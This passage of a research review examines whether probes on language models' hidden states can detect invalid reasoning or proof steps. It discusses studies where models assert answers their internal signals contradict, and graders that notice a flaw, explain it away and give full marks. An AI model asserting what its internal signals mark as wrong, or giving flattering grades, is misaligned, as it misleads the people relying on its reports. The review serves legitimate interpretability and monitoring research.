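A probe trained on one kind of problem may fail on another. For the 8B Llama model, the GSM8K probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 on GSM8K to 0.56 on KnowLogic, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Part of this drop comes from KnowLogic itself, since a probe trained on its questions reached only 0.67. Training on GSM8K instead of KnowLogic accounts for the remaining 0.11. GSM8K probes for the other five models scored between 0.60 and 0.73 on KnowLogic.

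The other models' tables all repeat the same three scores (0.82, 0.84 and 0.67) for probes tested on the kind of problem they were trained on. This looks like a copying error, so the size of the drop for those models is unreliable.

Probes usually transferred better within mathematics, but QwQ-32B's MATH probe scored only 0.55 on GSM8K. By contrast, the 8B Llama model's KnowLogic probe reached 0.81 on AIME, about as good as the probe trained on AIME. However, its calibration error there was 0.31, so it ranked the answers well but gave badly wrong probabilities. A probe moved to a new kind of problem with its old cut-off, such as "flag everything below 0.5", may therefore flag far too many answers or far too few.

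These probes transferred unevenly between kinds of short-answer problems, so a good score on MATH is weak evidence that a probe will score well on proof steps.

### Does the model use the signal?

The researchers also used the 8B Llama probe to cut reasoning short on MATH. They scored each intermediate answer with the probe and accepted the first one whose score passed a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and gave 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the full reasoning. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and kept the accuracy at 88.6%. Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers was less accurate, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same reasoning length.

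The model often kept reasoning after its hidden states indicated that it had the right answer, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it doesn't fully use this information. This gap between signal and behaviour is the opposite of bluffing, because the model was too slow to accept right answers. To detect a bluff, a probe must give a low score to a wrong answer that the model goes on to assert, but the stopping experiment mainly tests whether high scores are reliable.

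Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. A probe they trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the non-reasoning counterpart of the 8B reasoning model, did much worse on MATH than the reasoning model's probe. But the counterpart gives only one answer per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe.

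The amount of data or the design of the probe may explain some of this difference. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) trained a probe called LiLaVe on Llama 3.1 8B, which is also not a reasoning model. With about 5,000 examples for each set of problems, LiLaVe reached an AUROC of 0.88 on the MATH test problems, higher than the 0.84 that Zhang and colleagues got from the reasoning model. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because LiLaVe judged only final answers.

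### Later designs

Other researchers have changed the probe's input and target. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict success before the model had written anything. *Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the trained classifier with a comparison between each solution's hidden states and the averages for past successes and failures. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) labelled individual steps.

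| Study | What the method reads | What it predicts | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piotrowski and colleagues | Five layers at the last 16 tokens of a solution | Whether the final answer is right | AUROC of 0.78–0.93, against 0.60–0.79 for the model's stated confidence |
| Afzal and colleagues | One layer at the last token of the prompt | Whether the solution will reach the right answer | 60–76% accuracy, against 54–69% for a text baseline and 50% for chance |
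| Liang and colleagues | The change in all layers from the start of the reasoning to its end | Whether the final answer is right | 70.0% of AIME 2024 problems solved, against 56.7% with a plain vote |
| Ni and colleagues | All layers at every token of a step | Whether the step is correct | On proofs, 0.26–0.28 on a measure where random ranking scores 0.15 |

Piotrowski and colleagues make the most direct comparison between the internal signal and what the model says about its answer. They asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. On simple linear equations, these ratings had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.93 for LiLaVe. The gap was smaller on the MATH problems, where the ratings had 0.79 and LiLaVe 0.88. LiLaVe had the advantage of being trained on labelled answers, and a ten-point scale produces many ties. Still, the hidden states clearly held information about these answers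 that the ratings left out.

Much of that information is also available in the text. One baseline was a separate language model that other researchers had trained on more than 250,000 examples to judge solutions by reading them. It beat LiLaVe on three of the five sets of problems and lost on two, and the gap was never more than 0.06. LiLaVe takes far less compute, but its scores are not evidence that hidden states hold much information that a well-trained model could not get from the text.

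LiLaVe also did worse on answers that the model wrote at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token it ranks highest. On GSM8K, LiLaVe's AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.79 for answers written at temperature 0, depending on the training data, and between 0.87 and 0.91 at temperature 1.1. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that errors at high temperature are easier to detect. If they are right, probes are weakest on the errors that a model makes at temperature 0, which are likely to include many that it would assert with confidence.

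### Predicting success before the answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested hidden states from earlier in a chunk, before the model had reached its intermediate answer. For the 8B Llama model on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% near the end of the chunk. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through, 10% lower at the halfway point and 5% lower at the 95% mark. About 70% of the test answers seem to have been right, so the early accuracy is no better than always guessing "right". The rise just before the answer is firmer evidence because the probe clearly does better than that guess.

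Afzal and colleagues balanced their data so that half the solutions were right and guessing scored 50%. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, neither of which is a reasoning model, on three sets of math problems. Their probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written a token, and were 60% to 76.4% accurate at predicting whether the model would solve the problem. The probes beat the text baseline, an older and smaller language model called BERT, in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points.

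Before the solution begins, there is no reasoning to judge, so the probe can only be estimating how likely this model is to solve this problem. That is closer to recoverability than to the correctness of a step. On the olympiad problems, the Llama probe was 76.4% accurate before the solution began and 75.9% accurate after reading all of it. Reading the solution did not improve the prediction, which suggests that even at the end the probe was mostly measuring how hard the problem was. Such a signal would be low throughout a difficult proof, for valid and invalid steps alike.

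Mistral on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, was an exception. The probe's accuracy rose from 64.7% before the solution to 80.2% at its end, with most of the increase in the last tenth. The probe did gain information from the solution, but it may simply have been responding to the answer the model had just written.

### Comparing whole solutions

*CLUE* (Liang et al., 2025) introduced a method that needs no training beyond averaging. For each solution, the method subtracts the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, layer by layer. It averages these differences separately over 10,000 right solutions and 10,000 wrong ones. It then classifies a new solution as right if its difference is closer to the average for right solutions than to the average for wrong ones.

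Nemotron, a 1.5B reasoning model, generated 64 solutions to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. A plain majority vote among all 64 solved 17 problems (56.7%). A vote among the 16 solutions closest to the average of past successes solved 21 (70.0%), a gain of only four problems. For an 8B DeepSeek model, which already solved 90%, the gain was one problem.

The method was also much less useful for judging the stronger of the two models used to measure its accuracy. It judged 80.9% of Nemotron's AIME 2024 solutions correctly and caught 87.4% of the wrong ones. For Polaris, a 4B model, it was about as accurate, at 81.1%, but caught only 51.3% of the wrong solutions. Since 79.2% of Polaris's solutions were right, accepting all of them would have been nearly as accurate. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, caught 63.1% of Polaris's wrong solutions by reading only the text that followed the reasoning.

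Outside mathematics, on questions from fields such as law and physics, the method's accuracy dropped to about 60% for both models. The counts listed with these results appear to show that about 68% of Nemotron's solutions were wrong, in which case labeling every solution wrong would have been more accurate than the method. The 2026 version of the paper limits its claim to tasks with a reliable test of success, such as a known answer or an automatic checker, and natural-language proofs usually have neither.

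Liang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning separates right from wrong solutions more cleanly than training a model to imitate examples, because imitation gives the model no explicit feedback on failures. In their study, ranking solutions by the model's own hidden states helped imitation-trained models little or not at all. But the five DeepSeek models in Zhang and colleagues' study had also learned by imitation, and trained probes predicted correctness from their hidden states fairly well. The hidden states may have contained the information in both studies, and Liang and colleagues' comparison of averages may have been too crude to extract it.

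### When few steps are wrong

Even a fairly good probe produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Here is an invented example. Of 1,000 proof steps, 100 are invalid. A probe catches 70% of the invalid steps and wrongly flags 20% of the valid ones:

- 70 of the 100 invalid steps get a flag.
- 180 of the 900 valid steps get a flag.
- The probe raises 250 flags in total, of which 70, or 28%, are right.

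If the probe output only those flags, its AUROC would be 0.75, within the range many of these studies report. But anyone who took each flag as a sign that the model had registered a fault would be wrong 72% of the time. If half of the 1,000 steps were invalid, as in a balanced test set, about 78% of the probe's flags would be correct.

False alarms are more likely in longer proofs. If a probe wrongly flags each sound step with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, a sound ten-step proof has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of receiving no flags. The probe would therefore flag nearly nine out of ten sound proofs of that length. Probes have also so far done poorly at finding the step that failed, which is harder than predicting that a solution as a whole has failed.

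### From answers to the steps of proofs

Ni and colleagues come closest to testing proof steps. MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where some of them work, says in *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026) that they were to present the work at a leading language technology conference in July 2026.

Models attempted about 10,800 mathematics problems three times each, and either DeepSeek-R1 or the model itself then labeled every step as correct or incorrect. The probe reads the hidden states at each token of a step and uses a small neural network of under 10 million parameters to combine them into a probability that the step is correct. The test sets covered several kinds of problem. One of them, ProofNet, contains undergraduate theorems that the model has to prove in natural language, such as that adding a nonzero rational number to an irrational one gives an irrational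 number.

Their measure takes rare errors into account. They lower the threshold for flagging a step bit by bit, record what share of the flags are right at each level, and summarise the results in a single score. A perfect probe scores 1, and random ranking scores roughly the share of steps that are incorrect. For Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning switched off, the results were:

| How the steps are ranked | GSM8K | MATH | ProofNet |
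|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.061 | 0.173 | 0.153 |
| By the model's own token probabilities | 0.106 | 0.221 | 0.194 |
| By the hidden-state probe, with DeepSeek-R1's labels | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.281 |
| By the best language model trained to judge steps from text | 0.702 | 0.586 | 0.329 |

The probe scored over ten times as high as random ranking on GSM8K, but less than twice as high on ProofNet. The text-reading judges also scored much lower on ProofNet, so the drop is not limited to hidden states. Proof steps may be harder to judge, or the labels may be worse. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a version of the probe that read other internal data scored 0.155 on ProofNet, compared with 0.082 for random ranking and 0.263 for the best text-reading judge.

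Many of DeepSeek-R1's labels may be wrong. When the researchers labelled 193 ProofNet steps by hand, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them on 87%. At that rate, about 157 of the 1,211 labels for Qwen3-8B would be wrong, a large number given that DeepSeek-R1 marked only about 219 steps as incorrect. No probe could score very high against labels with this many errors, so the true signal could be stronger than 0.281 suggests.

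The labels also don't measure step validity exactly. The prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to check whether each step was logically correct and relevant, and to report errors that would keep the solution from being right. It could therefore pass an invalid step that didn't affect the solution, or fail a valid step because it was irrelevant. The prompt also included the reference solution, which may make DeepSeek-R1 more likely to accept weak steps that lead to the correct conclusion.

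Ni and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on, treating each sentence as a step. On ProofNet, the probe for the 32B model scored 0.682, slightly above the best text-reading judge at 0.646. This is the most encouraging result for proofs so far, but it can't be compared with the earlier 0.281 because they gave neither a random baseline nor the share of incorrect sentences. They checked DeepSeek-R1's labels by hand, but a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled these sentences. It was told to mark a sentence wrong if it contained an explicit error or contradicted an earlier sentence, so it might well have accepted important claims made without any support, which are the recurring fault in research-level proofs.

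Internal data seem to provide some information beyond the text. Combining a text-reading judge with a probe of the model's attention weights and token scores raised the result on ProofNet from 0.301 to 0.318 with one judge and from 0.310 to 0.327 with another. These gains are small, and surface features such as step length could account for part of any probe's score.

In the MBZUAI article, Artem Shelmanov, who helped lead the project, compares the probe to a lie detector that shows whether a model is hesitating. But hesitating is different from lying, and Shelmanov attributes the probe's success on unfamiliar kinds of problems to its reliance on confidence. If the probe measures confidence, a low score on an asserted step means that the model was unsure of the step, not that it represented the step as wrong. The probe would also give a high score to a wrong step that the model produced without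 hesitation, even if the error was obvious to a reader.

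## Do hidden states separate valid from invalid inferences?

Probes trained on answer labels may track the model's confidence or the problem's difficulty. Short logic problems give a cleaner test because researchers can change whether a conclusion follows while keeping the wording and subject almost the same. On these problems, probes have separated valid from invalid arguments almost perfectly. In a related task, a probe recovered the right answers from a model that said "yes" to nearly everything. However, that model's signal weakened as the number of premises grew, and how believable a conclusion is can distort a model's judgment of validity. Both limits matter for proofs because their steps often rely on distant premises and usually lead to believable conclusions.

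### Changing validity and little else

Consider the rule "if *n* is divisible by 4, then *n* is even". Adding a second premise gives four arguments, two valid and two invalid:

| Form | Second premise | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | *n* is divisible by 4 | *n* is even | Yes |
| Denying the antecedent | *n* is not divisible by 4 | *n* is not even | No |
| Affirming the consequent | *n* is even | *n* is divisible by 4 | No |
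| Modus tollens | *n* is not even | *n* is not divisible by 4 | Yes |

When *n* is 12, affirming the consequent reaches a true conclusion by an invalid step. Validity labels mark this step as wrong for every *n*, so a probe trained on them is closer to measuring step validity than any probe trained on answers.

Simple cues also fail to separate the valid forms from the invalid ones. The second premise either affirms or denies something, and it concerns either the first or the second half of the rule. Neither fact predicts validity on its own, since each possibility occurs in one valid and one invalid form. If a hidden state recorded only these two facts, each as a separate number, a probe that took a weighted sum of the numbers would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on an equal mix of the four forms, because validity depends on how the facts combine. If such a probe succeeds, the model has already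 combined them, though not necessarily to judge validity.

Without this kind of control, a perfect score can mean very little. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive (inferring the most likely explanation) reasoning. The probes scored 100% in cross-validation, which tests them on examples held out from training. But the examples of each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, and the paper's title attributes the result to task format. A probe that compares valid proofs from textbooks with invalid proofs from a model could likewise succeed by detecting differences in format rather than validity.

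### A small subspace for conditional arguments

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) built 10,720 arguments from the four forms in the table, using 14 families of wording. Some arguments were made of pronounceable nonsense words, which have no real-world plausibility. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, both with long reasoning switched off, had to reply 1 if the conclusion necessarily followed and 2 if it didn't. Probes for validity were more accurate at deeper layers and nearly perfect by layer 21 of 36 in Qwen and layer 24 of 48 in Gemma.

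The researchers also wanted to know how much of the hidden state the task required. They looked for a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of possible hidden states. The number of independent directions is its rank. To keep only the information in a subspace, they replaced each hidden state *h* with

μ + UUᵀ(*h* − μ),

where μ is the average hidden state on neutral text and the columns of U are the directions they kept. For example, suppose a hidden state is (5, 4, 7), the average is (1, 2, 3), and the subspace is the first number. Keeping the subspace gives (5, 2, 3). Removing it instead, which means putting I − UUᵀ in place of UUᵀ, gives (1, 4, 7).

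They adjusted U so that keeping only the subspace changed the model's output on the logic items as little as possible. This procedure never uses the correct answers, so it finds whatever produces the model's verdicts, whether they are right or wrong.

Keeping only two directions out of 4,096 at Qwen's layer 22, or one out of 3,840 at Gemma's layer 21, both middle layers, preserved almost all of the models' accuracy on the logic items but badly damaged performance on factual questions, working memory and multiplication. Removing these directions reduced accuracy on the logic items to about chance and left the other tasks largely unharmed. The results held for nonsense words and for three families of wording that the researchers had left out when choosing the directions.

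Most of the control tasks used the same two labels, "1" and "2", so if the subspace only controlled which label the model outputs, removing it would have hurt performance on those tasks too. Because removing the information changed the models' verdicts, the study is stronger evidence than a probe score alone.

Kean and Boix-Adsera describe the subspace as "core machinery for logic", but the result supports a narrower claim. One direction holds one number per token, which is enough to record a verdict but leaves little room for the computation needed to reach it. The models also answered nearly all of these items correctly, so the experiment shows that a validity signal exists when a model judges well, but it contains few cases in which a model endorsed an argument that its hidden states marked as invalid.

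In the final layers, the logic subspace began to support other tasks as well, which Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret as a shared output channel. A probe on those layers may be picking up the answer the model is about to give. If so, its output would tend to match the model's assertion, making it of little use for detecting bluffs.

### When the signal is better than the answer

A mismatch between signal and answer appears in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which uses problems about people standing in a line. A prompt gives the order of neighbours, shuffled, and then asks about the two people at the ends:

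- Bob is in front of Carol.
- Amy is in front of Bob.
- Carol is in front of Dan.
- Is Amy in front of Dan?

Half of the questions have the answer "yes". Each problem also has a reworded version with the same correct answer, in which some premises are turned around ("Bob is behind Amy") and the order of the premises is shuffled again.

Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning mode off, did little better than guessing on these problems with lines of up to 32 people. It answered "yes" to 96% of the original questions and 92% of the reworded ones, and got 55.5% and 59.5% right, respectively. It must therefore have answered "yes" to roughly nine in ten of the original questions whose answer was "no". Yet at the best layer, a probe on the hidden states at the answer position recovered the right answer with an AUROC of 1.00 for the original questions and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the reworded ones.

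A probe can have a good overall AUROC and still fail on the errors that the model asserts, but a perfect AUROC rules this out. So in this small setting, the signal was present even on the questions where the model wrongly said "yes".

The researchers also split the model's output into a part that was the same for every question and a part that varied with the right answer. They measured both in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The constant bias towards "yes" was 1.58, which by itself gives odds of about five to one, while the varying part was only 0.63. They suggest that this bias may have overwhelmed usable information, but they don't rule out errors earlier in the model's processing. On their reading, the case looks more like indifference than knowing misreport, since the right answer had little influence on what the model said.

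The task is also easier than it looks, partly because the question always concerns the ends of the line, so one premise is enough to answer it. Amy is at the front, so she never stands behind anyone. A model can identify her end from any premise that mentions her, without linking the premises into a chain. The probe's perfect score may therefore reflect only that the model found one such premise.

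Second, a "no" here always means the premises imply the opposite. If Dan asks whether he is in front of Amy, the premises refute the claim. But in most proof gaps, the earlier steps neither establish the claim nor refute it. The conditional arguments in Kean and Boix-Adsera's study, however, include gaps of this kind. For example, knowing that *n* is even doesn't settle whether 4 divides it.

### The signal fades in a small model

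For Qwen3.5-9B, the signal got weaker as the line got longer. On reworded problems, a probe at layer 26 had an AUROC of 0.98 for lines of 16 people, 0.75 for 64 and 0.54 for 256, which is about chance. Each length had only 30 pairs of problems. With about 15 questions of each kind, chance can easily move an AUROC near 0.5 by 0.1, so the overall decline is more reliable than the individual numbers. The researchers point out that the information could still be present at another layer or in a form their probe couldn't detect.

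Length only partly explains the decline. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, the same model's probe scored 0.90 with 256 people on the original wording but only 0.65 on the reworded version, in which some premises were turned around. The rewording evidently made a long problem much harder to read. The decline also doesn't occur in every model. In Gemma-4-31B, probes recovered the answer with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 for lines of up to 512 people.

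But Gemma's answers were also accurate. On problems with 512 people, whichever of "yes" and "no" it ranked higher as its first token was right 96–97% of the time. This larger model's signal stayed strong on long problems, and its answers reflected it. The smaller model had a large gap between signal and answer only on problems where the signal was strong, and on long problems the signal was weak. If proofs behave like long problems, many bluffs by weaker models would be cases of ignorance, in which the model has little internal signal that the step is wrong.

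Written reasoning closed most of the gap in performance. GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the original questions correctly without reasoning and 99.4% with a medium amount of reasoning, averaged over lines of up to 1,024 people. Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-5.4's hidden states, so we can't tell from these scores whether its internal signal changed too. But the improvement suggests that the 9B result may not apply to reasoning models, because the researchers made the 9B model answer immediately.

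### Believable conclusions

People tend to accept a bad argument when they agree with its conclusion. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but the error is easy to miss because roses are flowers. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) tested people and language models on similar arguments. Both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, regardless of its logic. Most were more sensitive to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable.

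In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2026) looked in hidden states for the source of models' tendency to confuse validity with plausibility. They found one direction that tracks whether an argument is valid and a similar direction that tracks whether its content is plausible. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's hidden states as it ran, a method called steering, changed its judgments of validity, and adding the validity direction changed its judgments of plausibility. Models whose two directions were more closely aligned also showed more of this bias in their answers.

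This is consistent with the success with nonsense words. Conclusions about nonsense are neither plausible nor implausible, so that test shows that a validity signal can exist without help from plausibility. It doesn't show which would have more influence if the two conflicted. Bertolazzi and colleagues also built steering directions that separate the two concepts, and using them reduced the bias and improved accuracy. So the models could separate validity from plausibility at least partly, even though they often mixed them up.

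Writing out the reasoning also reduced the bias. The 2025 version of *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* gives results for ten models on a scale where 0 means that plausibility had no effect. The models scored between 0.063 and 0.418 when they answered immediately, and between −0.006 and 0.147 when they wrote out their reasoning first. With written reasoning, every model judged more than 89% of the arguments correctly. Reasoning models should therefore be less vulnerable to this mistake, at least on short arguments supplied by someone else.

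A probe can inherit the same confusion without any loss of AUROC. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple demonstration that applies well here. Suppose a probe adds 1 to its score if a step is valid and 0.5 if its conclusion is believable:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid step | 1.5 | 1 |
| Invalid step | 0.5 | 0 |

Every valid step scores higher than every invalid one, so the AUROC is 1. But half a point of the score depends on whether the conclusion is believable, so when the scores are noisy, an invalid step is more likely to pass if its conclusion is believable.

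Klein showed that this happens in practice, though the tests used text such as restaurant reviews rather than logic. One set of probes learned to detect a reviewer's opinion of the service from examples where it matched the opinion of the food 90% of the time. Editing a review to change only the opinion of the food then moved the "service" score by 46–89% of the gap between good and bad service. These figures are for probes on Qwen2.5-7B with AUROCs within 0.01 of the best. When the two opinions were unrelated in the training examples, the shift dropped to 2–28%.

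Ordinary collections of model-written proofs have this flaw. Users normally ask for proofs of true statements, so the last line is believable however the model reaches it, and most of the earlier lines are probably believable too. A probe that relies on plausibility would classify the invalid step in the odd-number proof as valid, because the step's conclusion is familiar and true. To avoid this, a training set would need many invalid steps with true conclusions and some valid steps with surprising conclusions, and ordinary collections contain too few of either.

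### From short arguments to proof steps

In all of the logic experiments above, the prompt asked the model to judge whether an argument was valid or whether Amy was in front of Dan. A model writing a proof isn't asked such a question, so it may never perform the computation that the probe reads. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) comes a little closer to proof writing, because its models judge answers they wrote themselves. But the prompt asks whether the answer is correct only after the model has written it, and the probe reads the last layer just before the verdict. The probe therefore measures a judgment made on request, which has the same weakness as asking a model about its proof afterwards.

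The same paper gives a practical reason to doubt that probes will carry over from three-sentence arguments to a page of analysis. It uses a very simple probe, the difference between the average hidden states for the two classes, because probes with more tuning transferred worse even between answer formats such as "Yes/No" and "A/B", which is a much smaller change.

Unfamiliar terms are another difficulty. Kean and Boix-Adsera's arguments used nonsense words for the subject matter but kept the logical words. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* also replaced the relations "in front of" and "behind" with invented words, and told the models how the two words were related. On these reworded problems, the best probe for the 9B model scored only 0.68, compared with 0.615 for a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels. Novelty can't be the only cause, because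 a larger Qwen model did well with invented comparative words that worked like "taller". But mathematicians often define new relations, and a proof step that depends on a definition from the previous page is more like this failed case than like the successful nonsense arguments.

Proofs also leave premises out, whereas a conditional argument contains everything needed to judge it. A proof step may depend on an assumption from several paragraphs earlier and on a theorem that the writer doesn't name. To detect that the step is invalid, the model has to recall the theorem's conditions and find that one of them fails. A general-purpose representation of invalidity wouldn't help if the model never checked those conditions. Ni and colleagues got low scores on proof steps with long reasoning switched off, which fits this explanation, though label errors may also have contributed.

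Researchers could test this by applying the design of the logic tasks to proofs. They could take a proof that begins "Let *n* be odd" and later states "therefore *n*² − 1 is divisible by 8", and change only the opening, to "Let *n* be an integer not divisible by 4". The later sentence is valid in the first version and invalid in the second, since *n* = 2 gives *n*² − 1 = 3. If a probe could tell the two versions apart at that sentence, a page after the opening and without the model being asked anything, it would be detecting something close to step validity. The result could count as evidence about bluffing only if the model wrote such steps itself. Having the model grade full solutions that someone else wrote only partly meets this requirement.

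## What happens inside a model that accepts a flawed solution?

When a reasoning model accepts a flawed solution, probes on its hidden states often classify the solution as sound too, though this depends heavily on the type of flaw. In one study, probes detected many scrambled solutions that models had accepted, but they were little better than the models at detecting invented premises. When the model itself has produced a wrong answer, a probe trained to predict correctness usually rates the answer as more likely right than wrong. These results come from school and competition problems with short answers, so they are only indirect evidence about steps in natural-language proofs.

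### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Sun and colleagues call their dataset VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". It contains 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems, each with a correct final answer and a deliberate flaw. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, a newer set of solutions written by language models. There are four kinds of flaw:

- Missing premises: the researchers delete a fact from the problem, but the solution still uses it. For example, the problem no longer gives the size of a class, and the solution starts from 24 students anyway.
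- Shuffled reasoning: the steps appear in random order, so a total may come before the numbers that make it up.
- Missing reasoning: the solution lacks an essential step.
- Circular reasoning: Gemini 3 Flash wrote solutions that assert the answer in academic language without deriving it.

As with proofs of true theorems, checking the conclusion won't reveal the flaw.

Missing premises are the closest match to premise smuggling, the recurring fault in research-level proofs. Missing reasoning is a less convincing test. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution includes the calculation that 40 miles remain after the first stop, but omits 40 − 15 = 25 before giving the distance between the stops as 25 miles. The step is valid by this report's definition because 25 follows from the facts in the problem by elementary arithmetic.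 Graders were instructed to penalise logical leaps, but a model that accepts this solution may just be applying a looser standard.

### Models and people as graders

Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models: OpenAI's o1, GPT 5, GPT 5.4 and GPT 6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, DeepSeek R1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model graded solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing a flaw. The prompt gave six graded examples, including a shuffled solution and one with an invented premise.

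The models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems themselves. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse on flawed solutions with right answers:

| Grader | Flawed solutions with right answers that it marked down |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
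| Human participants | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

The other four models scored between R1 and Gemini.

The human participants were 195 American adults with at least a secondary education. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of their problems, and their rate of catching the flaws was only about 6 percentage points lower. For GPT 5, the difference was at least 43 points.

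The comparison favors the humans in two ways. They graded only solutions to GSM8K problems, while the models also graded solutions to harder problems from MATH, on which the models did worse. The humans were also stricter overall, marking down 16.9% of the sound solutions, compared with 9.5% for the strictest model. They were close to chance on solutions with missing reasoning, which fits the doubt about whether those solutions are really invalid.

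To see how the models went wrong, the researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify their written reasoning, or a summary of it where the developer hides the full text. Models often solved the problem themselves and then took a matching final answer as confirmation that the solution was correct. Some missed the flaw, while others noticed something odd and explained it away. In the cyclist problem, R1 wrote that the solution never mentioned the 15 miles, then supposed that the student had used them "internally". Haiku's labels matched human labels on only about three-quarters of a sample of 100, so the exact rates are uncertain.

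Explaining away a flaw is the behaviour most like bluffing here, because the model has registered something and still gives full marks. But some of these cases are debatable. One circular solution is to a problem about 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks for an equation that, according to the researchers, the student never wrote. The solution does say, in inflated language, that 20 trucks and double that number of cars make 60, which at least checks the answer, even if it doesn't derive it.

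### What the probes found

Sun and colleagues probed four open models: GPT-oss-20B and three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 235 billion parameters. They asked each model to judge a solution simply as correct or incorrect. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the solution, just before the model began its evaluation.

The probe was first trained on sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed solutions that it rejected. On new cases of these two kinds, the probe for GPT-oss-20B was about 89% accurate at its best layer. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, which were left out of the training data, the probe's accuracy fell below 50%.

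The 89% is less impressive than it looks. In all the training cases the model's verdict was right, so a probe could succeed by predicting the verdict instead of detecting the flaw:

| | Sound, accepted | Flawed, rejected | Flawed, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a probe that reads validity | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| Output of a probe that reads the coming verdict | Valid | Invalid | Valid |

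Only the last column separates the two probes, and there the real probe behaved more like one that reads the verdict. Probes trained on random labels scored only at chance, which shows that the original probe had found a real pattern, but that pattern could be the verdict.

The mix of flaws may also have contributed. GPT-oss-20B rejected 93.7% of the circular solutions but only 22.8% of the shuffled ones. If the model's reported rates hold across the whole dataset, about 73% of the rejected solutions had circular reasoning or missing premises, while about 77% of the accepted ones had shuffled or missing reasoning. The probe therefore had to detect flaws that were rare in its training data.

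Sun and colleagues then trained a probe on all the cases, including flawed solutions that the model had accepted. This partly answers the objection, because the model's verdict no longer predicts the label perfectly. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe's accuracy on the accepted flawed solutions was still near chance. Results for the Qwen models varied, but the probe was generally less accurate on flawed solutions the model accepted than on those it rejected.

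However, a probe with near-chance accuracy may still have found a signal. All the solutions in this group are flawed, so accuracy is the share that the probe flags. If it flagged 50% of them but only 15% of the sound solutions that the model accepted, those flags alone would give an AUROC of (1 + 0.50 − 0.15)/2 = 0.675, a weak but real signal. Ruling out a signal would require comparing flawed and sound solutions that the model accepted equally readily.

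### Some flaws leave a trace and others don't

A breakdown by flaw gives a different picture. For each kind of flaw, Sun and colleagues compared the share that the model's verdicts caught with the share that a probe trained on all the cases caught:

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: verdict / probe | Qwen3-4B: verdict / probe | Qwen3-235B: verdict / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% / 97.3% | 88.3% / 95.8% | 100.0% / 98.1% |
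| Missing premises | 68.2% / 66.4% | 63.0% / 68.0% | 73.2% / 78.0% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8% / 84.0% | 17.2% / 84.1% | 50.0% / 92.5% |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1% / 56.9% | 13.7% / 65.5% | 37.5% / 70.0% |

GPT-oss-20B accepted 77.2% of the shuffled solutions and rejected 22.8%, while the probe flagged 84.0%. Even if the probe flagged every rejected solution, the other 61.2 percentage points must come from solutions the model accepted, so the probe flagged at least 79% of the accepted ones. For missing reasoning, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 27%.

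Across all four flaws, the minimum is about 47% of the accepted flawed solutions. So the near-chance result may be an average of good detection for shuffled steps and poor detection for the other flaws. This averaging may also explain why the paper describes accepted flawed solutions as "linearly inseparable" from sound ones but later concludes that errors on shuffled and missing steps arise "despite internal detection".

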